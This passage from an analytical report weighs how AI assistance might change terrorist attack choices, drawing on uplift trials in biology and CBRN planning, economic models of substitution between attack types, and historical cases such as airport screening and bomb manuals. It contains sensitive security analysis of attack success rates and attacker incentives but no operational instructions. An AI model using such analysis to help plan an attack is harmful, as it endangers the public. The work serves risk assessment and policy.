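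The figure of 168 depends heavily on chances that nobody has measured. If the combined chance of getting through the complex attack's other stages were 0.0002 rather than 0.002, the attack would have to be 1,680 times as deadly as the simple one. The threshold would fall if AI also helped with those stages. Raising each of the complex attack's three other chances by half, in addition to the improvement in knowledge, would bring its success rate to about 0.34%. If the simple attack's other stages stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 46. None of the simple attack's other chances could rise by half, because that would push each above 1. A complex attack therefore has more room to benefit from an assistant that helps a little at every stage.

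In the second model, an attack's chance of success equals that of its least likely stage. This suits cases where the stages are closely linked and anyone who can complete the hardest one can complete the others. The table applies both models to the same numbers. It includes a second version of the complex attack, whose other stages also have a combined chance of success of 0.002 but are more evenly difficult.

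| Attack (invented numbers) | Other stages | Knowledge, before and after | Success if stages multiply | Success if the weakest stage decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.6 | 15.1% → 30.2% | 30% → 60% |
| Complex, limited by practical skill | 0.5, 0.2, 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.5 | 0.01% → 0.1% | 2% → 2% |
| Complex, limited by knowledge | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 → 0.5 | 0.01% → 0.1% | 5% → 10% |

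If an attack's chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage, better knowledge helps the two complex attacks equally. If it instead equals the chance at the weakest stage, better knowledge does nothing for the attack limited by practical skill, however deadly that attack would be. The attack limited by knowledge gains 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for the simple attack, so it would need to be only just over six times as deadly to add more expected harm. Its chance of success stops rising at 10% because other stages then become the weakest.

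Real attacks probably lie between the two models. A disciplined person may do well at both secrecy and practical work, but getting materials may depend on luck. Under either model, a large improvement in written knowledge can increase the danger a lot or hardly at all, depending on the remaining stages.

### The first uplift studies

Controlled uplift studies compare people who have an AI system with similar people who do not. The two best-known early ones, both from 2024, concerned biology. As Gupta and colleagues summarise them, the RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The difference in viability between the two groups' plans was not statistically significant. OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students either the web alone or the web and GPT-4. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant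 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023 and GPT-4 is several generations old. Both studies also measured only what participants wrote, so they did not test whether anyone could carry out the work.

### Newer tests of planning and problem-solving

AI now helps novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those.

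The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Some participants were apparently asking poor questions or overruling good answers, so people who learn to use AI well could gain more. But answering difficult questions is only part of the knowledge stage, and the study does not show how much better the novices would have done in a laboratory.

The largest study of attack planning had smaller and more uneven results. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little training in the relevant science and assigned them to write hypothetical attack plans in one of the four CBRN domains. One group used a pre-release AI model from the start, another used only public tools such as a search engine, and a third first planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

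The team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch with AI and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and a repeat of the test showed no material uplift.

These scores are expert guesses about plans that nobody carried out, and the experts disagreed sharply. Technical specialists gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average chance of about 2.6% of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at almost 20%. Neither percentage can be treated as a real success rate. A difference in scores between groups of plans can still be informative, because the same kinds of expert rated both groups.

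In trials with trained scientists, AI also led to better plans, but they still fell short. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six participants who had only the internet.

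Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still contained two critical failures. This resembles the model in which the weakest stage determines the outcome, because a protocol with four fatal errors fails just as one with six does. The number of working protocols could therefore grow slowly at first and then faster once the last few errors disappear. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and executing it.

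When Anthropic later evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it again found a difference between experts and other users. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic staff with science backgrounds, who were not weapons specialists, also tried to design harmful agents with the model, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

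A defensive exercise gave a more impressive result. Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using AI and asked them to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. With only five teams this is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI can already make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge. Based on all its tests, Anthropic concluded that the model might cross the company's threshold for concern about known chemical and biological weapons.

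Some developers now use another AI model as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus using either the new Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial therefore measures only what Beam adds to existing AI. It was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

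### Laboratory trials

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that an untrained person's main barrier in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded.

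The groups were far too small to establish a difference, and staff offered help to participants who got stuck. The pilot did show one way AI can fail at teaching practical work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The problem apparently went away when the researchers switched to o1.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which began in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided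 a laboratory and supplies but no scientific instruction, and the AI models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate is very imprecise because only nine participants succeeded. The data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

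Other measures from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers fitted this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

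Few participants in either group finished, although the team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. Both groups could find written instructions, so much of the remaining difficulty probably lay in carrying them out. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because demonstrations teach manual skills better than text does.

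A lack of tacit knowledge explained only part of the difficulty. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it seemed to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. In another task, AI models often gave participants wrong information about DNA sequences and supplies, which was a failure of knowledge. Newer models with better biological knowledge could remove that obstacle without getting any better at teaching manual skills.

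The trial does not show how much today's models could help a novice. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and had a researcher on the study, notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants may also have used the models badly, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. But the researchers supplied the materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not. METR argues for repeating such trials about every six months and starting to design trials that measure how much AI helps experts.

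Hong and colleagues' result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely given such a result. If novices attempting attacks were the only source of risk, and the chances of success at each stage multiplied, an outbreak would be five times as likely. The forecasters may have expected other stages to hold novices back, or thought that much of the risk came from experts or accidents.

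The trials so far show larger gains on computers than in laboratories, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes. The gains were about 4.2 times and 1.4 times respectively, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different participants, models and tasks. The difference fits the distinction between written and tacit knowledge. Scores on biology questions therefore probably overstate how much AI raises the chance that a complex attack succeeds, although the overstatement could shrink as models get better at guiding practical work.

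### The missing trials of conventional attacks

No comparable published trial appears to exist for conventional attacks. The evidence on biology exists partly because organizations paid for it, including the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio (which supports biosecurity work). METR puts the cost of the 153-person trial they helped fund at $1.9 million. Ethics also limits any experiment about planning violence, although the biology trials show that researchers can use harmless substitute tasks.

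The closest evidence comes from the parts of CBRN planning that other attacks share, such as logistics and secrecy. In Gupta and colleagues' chemical trial, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science, and the operational improvement was too small to meet their standard for material uplift. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 described it as very strong at logistics and other high-level planning. Neither finding shows that AI would make a conventional attacker more likely to succeed, since someone with a better plan could still fail because of stress or inexperience.

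The lack of trials does not mean the uplift is small. The doubling of the knowledge stage in the simple attack above was an assumption, and nobody has measured the real effect. Even a much smaller improvement could matter. If AI made success at the knowledge stage only 1.4 times as likely (the laboratory estimate, borrowed purely for illustration), the overall success rate would rise from 15.1% to 21.2%. A trial with about 75 people in each group would usually miss that difference, and one with an 80% chance of detecting it would need more than 600 in each.

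Conventional attacks might equally gain very little, because people can already find much of the relevant information without AI. Brobst expects AI to matter most for conventional attacks, while Glazzard and his co-authors are sceptical. Both views rest on reasoning and on reports of individual cases, which have no comparison group.

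## What does economic theory predict when one kind of attack becomes cheaper?

Uplift trials assign people a task, but real attackers choose which attack to attempt. Economists have modelled that choice since the 1970s, mostly to predict what happens when a government makes one kind of attack harder. The same theory applies when AI makes one kind easier.

### The rational-choice model

In this theory, "rational" means only that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of their options in light of their aims, which can be monstrous. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero's *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005) traces the idea to reformers such as Jeremy Bentham, who held that punishment deters crime because people act in their own interest.

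Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, models a potential hijacker as comparing the expected value of a hijacking with that of the alternatives, using their own estimate of the risk of capture. One example is the hijackers who demanded ransom and a parachute. The first, in 1971, was never found. Seventeen others tried the same method and all failed. The eleven who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. Landes argues that by the end of 1972 the expected return was too low to attract anyone else.

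Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, model an organisation with limited resources, which it divides between attacks and legal activities such as propaganda. Legal activities bring a certain gain, while an attack may fail. If π is the chance of success and U is the value the group places on an outcome, the group chooses the division that maximises

expected value = π × U(success) + (1 − π) × U(failure)

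A group gains if its attack succeeds and suffers a penalty, such as wasted money or captured members, if it fails. Either way, it keeps its existing assets and its gains from legal activities.

The group must also divide its attack budget among types of attack. Each type has diminishing returns, so the group spends on each until the last dollar spent on every type brings the same expected gain. If one type becomes cheaper, a dollar spent on it buys more, and the group moves money toward it. Some of that money may come from other attacks and some from legal activities.

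### Substitution and resource effects

When moderate-harm attacks become cheaper, a group tends to switch toward them and away from costly attacks, which is the substitution effect. The group's budget also goes further, so it can spend more on all types of attack, which is the resource effect. The two effects usually push the number of costly attacks in opposite directions.

Suppose a group has 100 units to spend each year and uses them on eight moderate-harm attacks at 10 units each and one costly attack at 20. If the cost of a moderate-harm attack then halves to 5, the same plan costs 60 units and leaves 40. The table gives three possible responses, all with invented numbers.

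| Response | Moderate-harm attacks | Costly attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more on moderate-harm attacks (90 units) | 18 | 0.5 |
| Divide the budget as before (80 and 20 units) | 16 | 1 |
| Keep to eight moderate-harm attacks (40 units) | 8 | 3 |

The price change is the same in each row, so the group's preferences determine whether the number of costly attacks halves, stays the same or triples. Half an attack a year means one every two years.

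Economists summarise the two effects with the Slutsky equation, a standard result about how buyers respond to prices:

ε = σ − α × η

Here ε is the percentage change in costly attacks when the cost of moderate-harm attacks changes by 1%. The substitution effect is σ, and the resource effect is α × η, where α is the share of the budget spent on moderate-harm attacks and η is the percentage rise in costly attacks when the budget grows by 1%.

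With α = 0.8 and η = 1, a σ of 0.3 gives ε = −0.5, so a 10% fall in the cost of moderate-harm attacks raises the number of costly attacks by about 5%. A σ of 1.2 gives ε = 0.4, and the same fall lowers that number by about 4%.

For an established organisation, the number of costly attacks would probably change little in either direction. AI mainly reduces the cost of knowledge, which is only part of the cost of an attack. If knowledge made up a tenth of the cost of a moderate-harm attack and AI halved it, the attack would become 5% cheaper, and the number of costly attacks would rise by about 2.5% or fall by about 2%. Most lone attackers attack only once, so they cannot spend the savings on a series of attacks, but they could spend them on a more ambitious one.

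Some evidence suggests that resource limits affect terrorist groups in practice. Enders and Sandler found that increases in terrorism lasted when they came during quiet periods, but not when terrorism was already high. Enders (2007), in *Terrorism*, a survey of the empirical research, considers this pattern consistent with a limit on resources. But police pressure may also rise when attacks do, which could produce the same pattern.

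### Complements

Complements are attack types that rise or fall together, because what helps one helps the other. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found strong evidence of both substitutes and complements in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. In one example of substitution, hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but some other attacks increased. A theory that allowed only for substitution would not explain all of these data.

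The resource effect can turn two types of attack into complements, as in the last row of the table above. Attacks can also be complements when one increases the impact of another. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, argues that the anthrax letters of 2001 complemented the attacks of 11 September because each had more influence on a frightened public than it would have had alone. He thinks different people carried out the two attacks and infers the link from their timing, so this is an interpretation of one case.

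A general-purpose AI assistant could make many types of attack easier at once, because secrecy, logistics and problem-solving are useful in almost any attack. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) treats know-how, money, weapons, recruits and public support as a single stock of capacity, and assumes that expected damage grows faster than the stock. Its main example is al-Qaeda, whose attacks became far more destructive between 1998 and 2001 than its growth in resources would suggest. If this is right, general help from AI would disproportionately increase the danger of large attacks. But the relationship between capacity and damage is a modelling assumption, and al-Qaeda is an extreme case.

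### A numerical choice model

The budget model suits organisations that attack repeatedly. For individuals who each choose one course of action, economists use discrete choice models, in which every option has a weight. The chance that a person chooses an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose 1,000 people with a grievance each choose between no attack, a moderate-harm attack and a catastrophic attack, with probabilities proportional to invented weights of 900, 99 and 1. On average, 99 attempt a moderate-harm attack and one attempts a catastrophic attack. If AI triples the moderate weight to 297, the weights add up to 1,198. Moderate-harm attempts then rise to 1,000 × 297 ÷ 1,198, or about 248, and catastrophic attempts fall to about 0.83.

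| Change in weights | No attack | Moderate-harm attempts | Catastrophic attempts | Moderate-harm attempts per catastrophic attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Moderate × 3 | 751 | 248 | 0.83 | 297 |
| Both × 3 | 750 | 248 | 2.5 | 99 |
| Moderate × 3, catastrophic × 10 | 746 | 246 | 8.3 | 30 |

The mix of attacks depends on how much one weight changes relative to the other. When both triple, the ratio of moderate-harm to catastrophic attacks stays at 99 to 1, but catastrophic attempts rise to 2.5. The total number of attacks depends on newcomers, people who would otherwise have attacked no one. In the second row, almost all of the 149 extra moderate-harm attackers are newcomers, with 900 newcomers for every person diverted from a catastrophic attempt.

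The second row shows some diversion, but the growth in moderate-harm attempts far outweighs it. Suppose a moderate-harm attempt causes 5 expected deaths and a catastrophic one causes 100, as in the first invented example at the start of this report. Diversion then prevents about 17 deaths, while the extra moderate-harm attempts cause about 745. The diversion would also disappear if the catastrophic weight rose by only 20% while the moderate weight tripled, since the number of catastrophic attempts would return to one.

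A tenfold rise in the catastrophic weight can result from AI cutting both knowledge costs by the same percentage. In the usual version of the model, each weight is an exponential function of the option's benefits minus its costs, so removing 1.1 units of cost triples a weight and removing 2.3 units multiplies it by ten. If the knowledge cost is 2.2 units for a moderate-harm attack and 4.6 for a catastrophic one, halving both produces the last row of the table. The catastrophic weight rises more because that attack required more knowledge. This assumes that would-be attackers notice the saving and that it matters to them. Someone who knows they could never get the materials might not respond at all.

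### When some people want only mass death

The model assumes that a more attractive option draws the same proportion of people from every other option. This assumption, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, is a well-known weakness. In the second row, about 16.5% of non-attackers switch to a moderate-harm attack, and so do about 16.5% of those who would have attempted a catastrophe.

In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) explains the problem with a standard example. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that differs only in color. One would expect the bus passengers to split between the two buses and the drivers to keep driving. The model instead predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which means some drivers would switch to a bus. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise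 and Hausman (1978) called the assumption "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a method that lets preferences vary between people.

Preferences probably vary widely among attackers. Suppose that only two of the 1,000 people would ever consider a catastrophic attack. Each gives a weight of 50 to a catastrophic attack, 49 to no attack and 1 to a moderate-harm attack. The other 998 choose between no attack and a moderate-harm attack. The starting totals are still 900 people who don't attack, 99 moderate-harm attempts and 1 catastrophic attempt. If the moderate weight triples for everyone, there are again about 248 moderate-harm attempts, but catastrophic attempts fall only from 1 to 0.98, so there is almost no diversion.

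The size of the separate group has little effect on diversion but a large one on escalation. The table also includes a version with 20 people in this group. They are less committed and give weights of 94 to no attack, 1 to a moderate-harm attack and 5 to a catastrophic one.

| Change in weights | Catastrophic attempts if everyone is alike | Separate group of 2 | Separate group of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
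| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate × 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both × 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Moderate × 3, catastrophic × 10 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Catastrophic halved | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Two potential attackers can never make more than two attempts, however easy the method becomes, while a group of 20 includes more people whom difficulty has been holding back. An increase in catastrophic attempts therefore depends on how many people want a catastrophe but don't yet think it is worth trying, and that number is unknown.

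The error can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 people would never attack anyone, and the other 200 are alike, with weights of 100 for no attack, 99 for a moderate-harm attack and 1 for a catastrophic one. Tripling the moderate weight then raises moderate-harm attempts only from 99 to about 149 and halves catastrophic attempts from 1 to about 0.5. Diversion is larger here because the moderate-harm option draws from a small pool of people who are already close to violence. This diversion would be a real benefit if the people planning catastrophes also found ordinary attacks attractive.

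The evidence better supports the view that people who pursue catastrophic attacks are a separate group from those who use easier methods. Enders reports that attackers switch most readily between logistically similar activities, and a catastrophic project usually has little in common with a shooting. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda also kept pursuing unconventional weapons when easier methods were available. But neither point measures how many people would switch.

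Enders and Sandler (2001) advise governments to push terrorists toward less harmful attacks. In the model, making catastrophic attacks harder does this much better than making moderate-harm attacks easier. If all attackers are alike, halving the catastrophic weight cuts catastrophic attempts to 0.5 and adds only about 0.05 moderate-harm attempts. Even with a separate group of two, catastrophic attempts fall by a third.

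### Are terrorists rational choosers?

The theory would fail directly only if terrorists did not respond to incentives, though many people doubt that it applies to them. Caplan (2006), in *Terrorism*, distinguishes this kind of irrationality from two others: departing from narrow self-interest and holding badly mistaken expectations. He argues that active terrorists arguably do both of the latter. Selfless people still respond to costs, and misinformed people respond to what they believe the costs to be.

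Mentally ill attackers might ignore costs, so Landes tested whether mentally ill hijackers were harder to deter than others. If they were, their share of hijackers should have risen once capture became nearly certain in 1973. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before then to mental institutions (25%), and 2 of the 12 caught from 1973 to 1976 (17%). Landes concluded that mentally ill hijackers were no less deterred than others, but 12 cases are too few to rule out a substantial rise. The true share in the later period could plausibly have been almost half.

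Sandler fits suicide attackers into the theory by describing their choice as a "corner solution", meaning that one option is so far ahead of the others that small changes in cost make no difference. He argues that this can also apply to the leaders who send them. People fixated on mass death may be in the same position, in which case cheaper conventional attacks would not divert them.

Another objection is that terrorists are not really pursuing political goals. The essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* argues that terrorist groups are generally ineffective and sabotage their own aims, and that their members mainly want status and belonging. A defender of the model can reply that status is a payoff like any other. But if an economist may assume whatever payoff fits an attacker's behaviour, the model fits every outcome and so predicts nothing. It is testable only when someone measures a change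 in cost separately and then checks whether behaviour changed as predicted. If attackers do want status, a method that AI makes easy might bring less prestige and so attract fewer people than its low cost would suggest.

Preferences may also change over time. Clauset and colleagues (2010) studied attacks in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and found that Palestinian groups responded to strategic conditions, including public support and competition with rival groups, but that these relationships often varied considerably. Weights estimated from one conflict could therefore be wrong for another, or for the same groups a few years later.

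Most of this research concerns people with political aims. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), for example, defines terrorism as violence in pursuit of a political objective. Mass shooters who want fame or revenge may value the outcomes of an attack quite differently, and they include some of the lone individuals for whom AI could make the most difference. The choice model can describe them too, but economists' evidence on substitution comes mostly from other attackers.

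## What happened when the cost of an attack type changed in the past?

The theory of substitution predicts that attackers respond when a method becomes easier or harder, but not how strongly they respond, or how many switch to another attack and how many give up. Past cases offer some evidence on both questions. The best-measured ones are those where a government made a method harder, because security measures start on a known date. Other methods have become easier, as bombing did with dynamite, but those changes were gradual and much more poorly recorded.

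### Airport screening

Between 1968 and 1972 there were 124 hijackings of American aircraft, counting failed attempts. There was one in 1973, and there were ten from 1974 to 1976. From January 1973 American airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage, and in February the United States and Cuba, the main destination, agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. The authorities caught 15% of the 1968 hijackers and 60% of the 1972 hijackers within a year. They caught all the hijackers from 1973 to 1976.

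To estimate the effect of these changes, Landes fitted a statistical model to the years before mandatory screening, relating the number of hijackings to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He estimated that without screening, and with the chance of capture held at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 hijackings up to late 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place.

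Hijacking could also have been a fad that was fading anyway. Landes tested this by using hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad in the peak years would have prevented 19 to 23 American hijackings, while raising the chance of capture to 80%, from an average of 45%, would have prevented 68 to 78. The measure is imperfect because other countries may have tightened security around the same time, but the estimates suggest that the risk of capture mattered more than the fad.

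Landes counted only hijackings, so his study cannot show whether would-be hijackers did something else instead. Enders and Sandler looked for such substitution in quarterly counts of several types of international attack. Their model predicts the count of each type from the earlier counts of every type, which captures how the types move together. It also estimates how far each type departed from its expected path after each of six policies began.

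| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, barricade missions, assassinations |
| Fortified embassies (long run) | Barricade missions | Assassinations |
| Reagan's "get tough" policy of 1984–86 | No noticeable long-term effect | No noticeable long-term effect |

In a barricade mission, attackers seize a building and hold hostages inside it. The "get tough" policy consisted of two laws and an air raid on Libya.

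Enders later described the switch away from hijacking as one for one. Bocchino writes in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, that metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention practices, summarises a 2006 review of five studies, which similarly found that tighter airport security led to about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the total. But four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are closer to repeated analyses of one episode than to independent confirmations. Public Safety Canada's summary of the review adds that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

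The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. A successful assassination always kills someone, while many hijackers of the period wanted only a ransom or a flight to Cuba. The NSF, the American science agency that funded some of this research, reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers who bypassed protected buildings and went after people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. Hijackings became rarer but could still be deadly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 began with four hijackings, 28 years after screening became mandatory.

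The hijackers' aims may explain why some of them switched to other kinds of attack and others stopped. In 1969, 96% of those who hijacked American aircraft were trying to reach Cuba, which kidnapping a diplomat would not have helped them do. Criminologists later analysed hijackings around the world and found that security measures reduced those by people without terrorist aims but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. If so, the detectors did not push many terrorists out of hijacking, and some of the rise in other terrorist attacks after 1973 must have had another cause.

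Research using the Global Terrorism Database has found less switching than Enders and Sandler did. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, tested three security measures and looked for later changes in attackers' weapons, targets and types of attack. The measures worked, and in most cases attackers did not switch. Another analysis of the same database followed only groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. Some of their other kinds of attack rose afterward, while others fell along with hijackings. The results may differ partly because Enders and Sandler studied only international attacks, while the database also covers domestic ones. Groups that can operate across borders probably have more alternatives.

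### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied the same question for burglary, robbery and other crimes. They call it displacement when offenders respond to a preventive measure by changing their place, time, target, method or type of crime. Sometimes crime instead also falls in places or among targets that the measure did not protect, which they call diffusion of benefits.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime and concluded that displacement was the exception. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators looked for displacement or diffusion (crime also falling beyond a measure's targets) 572 times and found displacement in 26% of cases and diffusion in 27%.

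| Kind of change | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The overall balance depends heavily on studies of place, where diffusion was more common than displacement. For changes of method and type of crime, which are closest to an attacker's choice between weapons, displacement was more common than diffusion, but it occurred in only about a quarter of cases. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement from place to place cancelled only part of the benefit on average.

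These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation had evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many evaluations were too weak to support a confident answer. Evaluations also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to another police area or to crimes that victims rarely report.

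According to the centre's guide, displacement depends on strong motivation, familiarity with an alternative, and an opportunity to use it. Career criminals are more likely to switch than opportunists. Even motivated offenders tend to choose targets and methods like those they already know, because learning a very different crime takes time and effort. Terrorists resemble career criminals in motivation, which may be why displacement appears more often in the hijacking research than in this review.

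### Fewer attacks, more deaths

Enders and Sandler also found that international terrorism became less frequent but deadlier after the Cold War. Bocchino reports that incidents directed at the United States began to decline soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, while the typical incident became far deadlier. Terrorists also moved from small bombs to larger ones. Enders and Sandler attribute the decline to reduced state sponsorship and waning interest in Marxism, and the rise in deaths to religious fundamentalism. These are changes in who the attackers were and what they wanted, so the average attack could become deadlier without any method becoming easier or less expensive.

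After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tightened security at home. If this had pushed attackers toward easier targets, attacks on Americans abroad should have risen. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) examined the years 1994 to 2013 and found that attacks on American targets fell both at home and abroad. It argues that most groups hostile to the United States were busy with local conflicts and could not easily strike far away. The United States was also attacking al-Qaeda directly, so security at home may not have caused the fall abroad.

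The attacks that remained were deadlier. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, the share still rose by 18 percentage points, and there was no significant change for other countries' targets. With a rise from 23% to 64%, the number of fatal attacks would have increased unless the total number of attacks fell by almost two-thirds. The proposed explanation is that when attacks become harder, groups carry out only those they expect to have the greatest effect.

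If that explanation is right, making attacks easier would lead groups to carry out marginal ones they had previously not bothered with. The average attack might then become less deadly even as total deaths rose, so a fall in deaths per attack would be poor evidence that the danger was receding.

### Dynamite and bomb manuals

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and by the 1880s Irish republicans and anarchists were using it in Britain and the United States. Bombings clearly increased and became a regular form of political violence. Most killed few people or none. The 1920 Wall Street bombing, among the deadliest of the era, killed 38. Bombs did not displace older weapons. Anarchists killed the president of France in 1894 and the empress of Austria in 1898 with blades, and the king of Italy in 1900 and the president of the United States in 1901 with guns.

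Nobody kept a consistent count of attacks before and after 1867, so it is impossible to say how much of the violence dynamite caused. At about the same time, anarchists were developing the idea of "propaganda of the deed", violence meant to inspire others, and a growing popular press reported each attack. Another important difference from AI is that dynamite changed what people could obtain, because mines and building sites used it in large quantities, whereas a chatbot changes only what they know.

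Bomb-making manuals are a purer case of knowledge becoming easier to get. Anarchists were printing instructions by the 1880s, commercial publishers were selling them in the 1970s, and copies began to circulate online in the 1990s. Yet terrorist bombings in the United States were far more common in the early 1970s than in the 1990s. The political movements behind the earlier bombings had faded, which evidently mattered more than the wider availability of instructions.

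Manuals have still helped particular attackers. Prosecutors said that the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had learned bomb-making from an al-Qaeda online magazine. A few such cases may reflect an effect too small to show in national totals, or no effect at all, since the brothers might have found similar instructions elsewhere. There is little sign that manuals made people abandon other weapons or made catastrophic attacks feasible.

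### Vehicle attacks and the spread of an idea

Almost every adult can drive, so a vehicle attack already required almost no new knowledge when jihadist propaganda began to recommend the method, first in al-Qaeda's online magazine in 2010 and then through Islamic State's spokesman in 2014. The propaganda could still spread the idea of using an ordinary vehicle as a weapon.

The main wave in Western countries came later, after a man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016. Over the next 16 months, attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. In 2018 a man with no jihadist connections carried out a vehicle attack in Toronto. The timing suggests that one highly visible success persuaded more people to use this method than years of propaganda had, although Islamic State was also near the height of its influence in Europe. Vehicle attacks became more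 common, but no later attack in these cities was nearly as deadly as the one in Nice.

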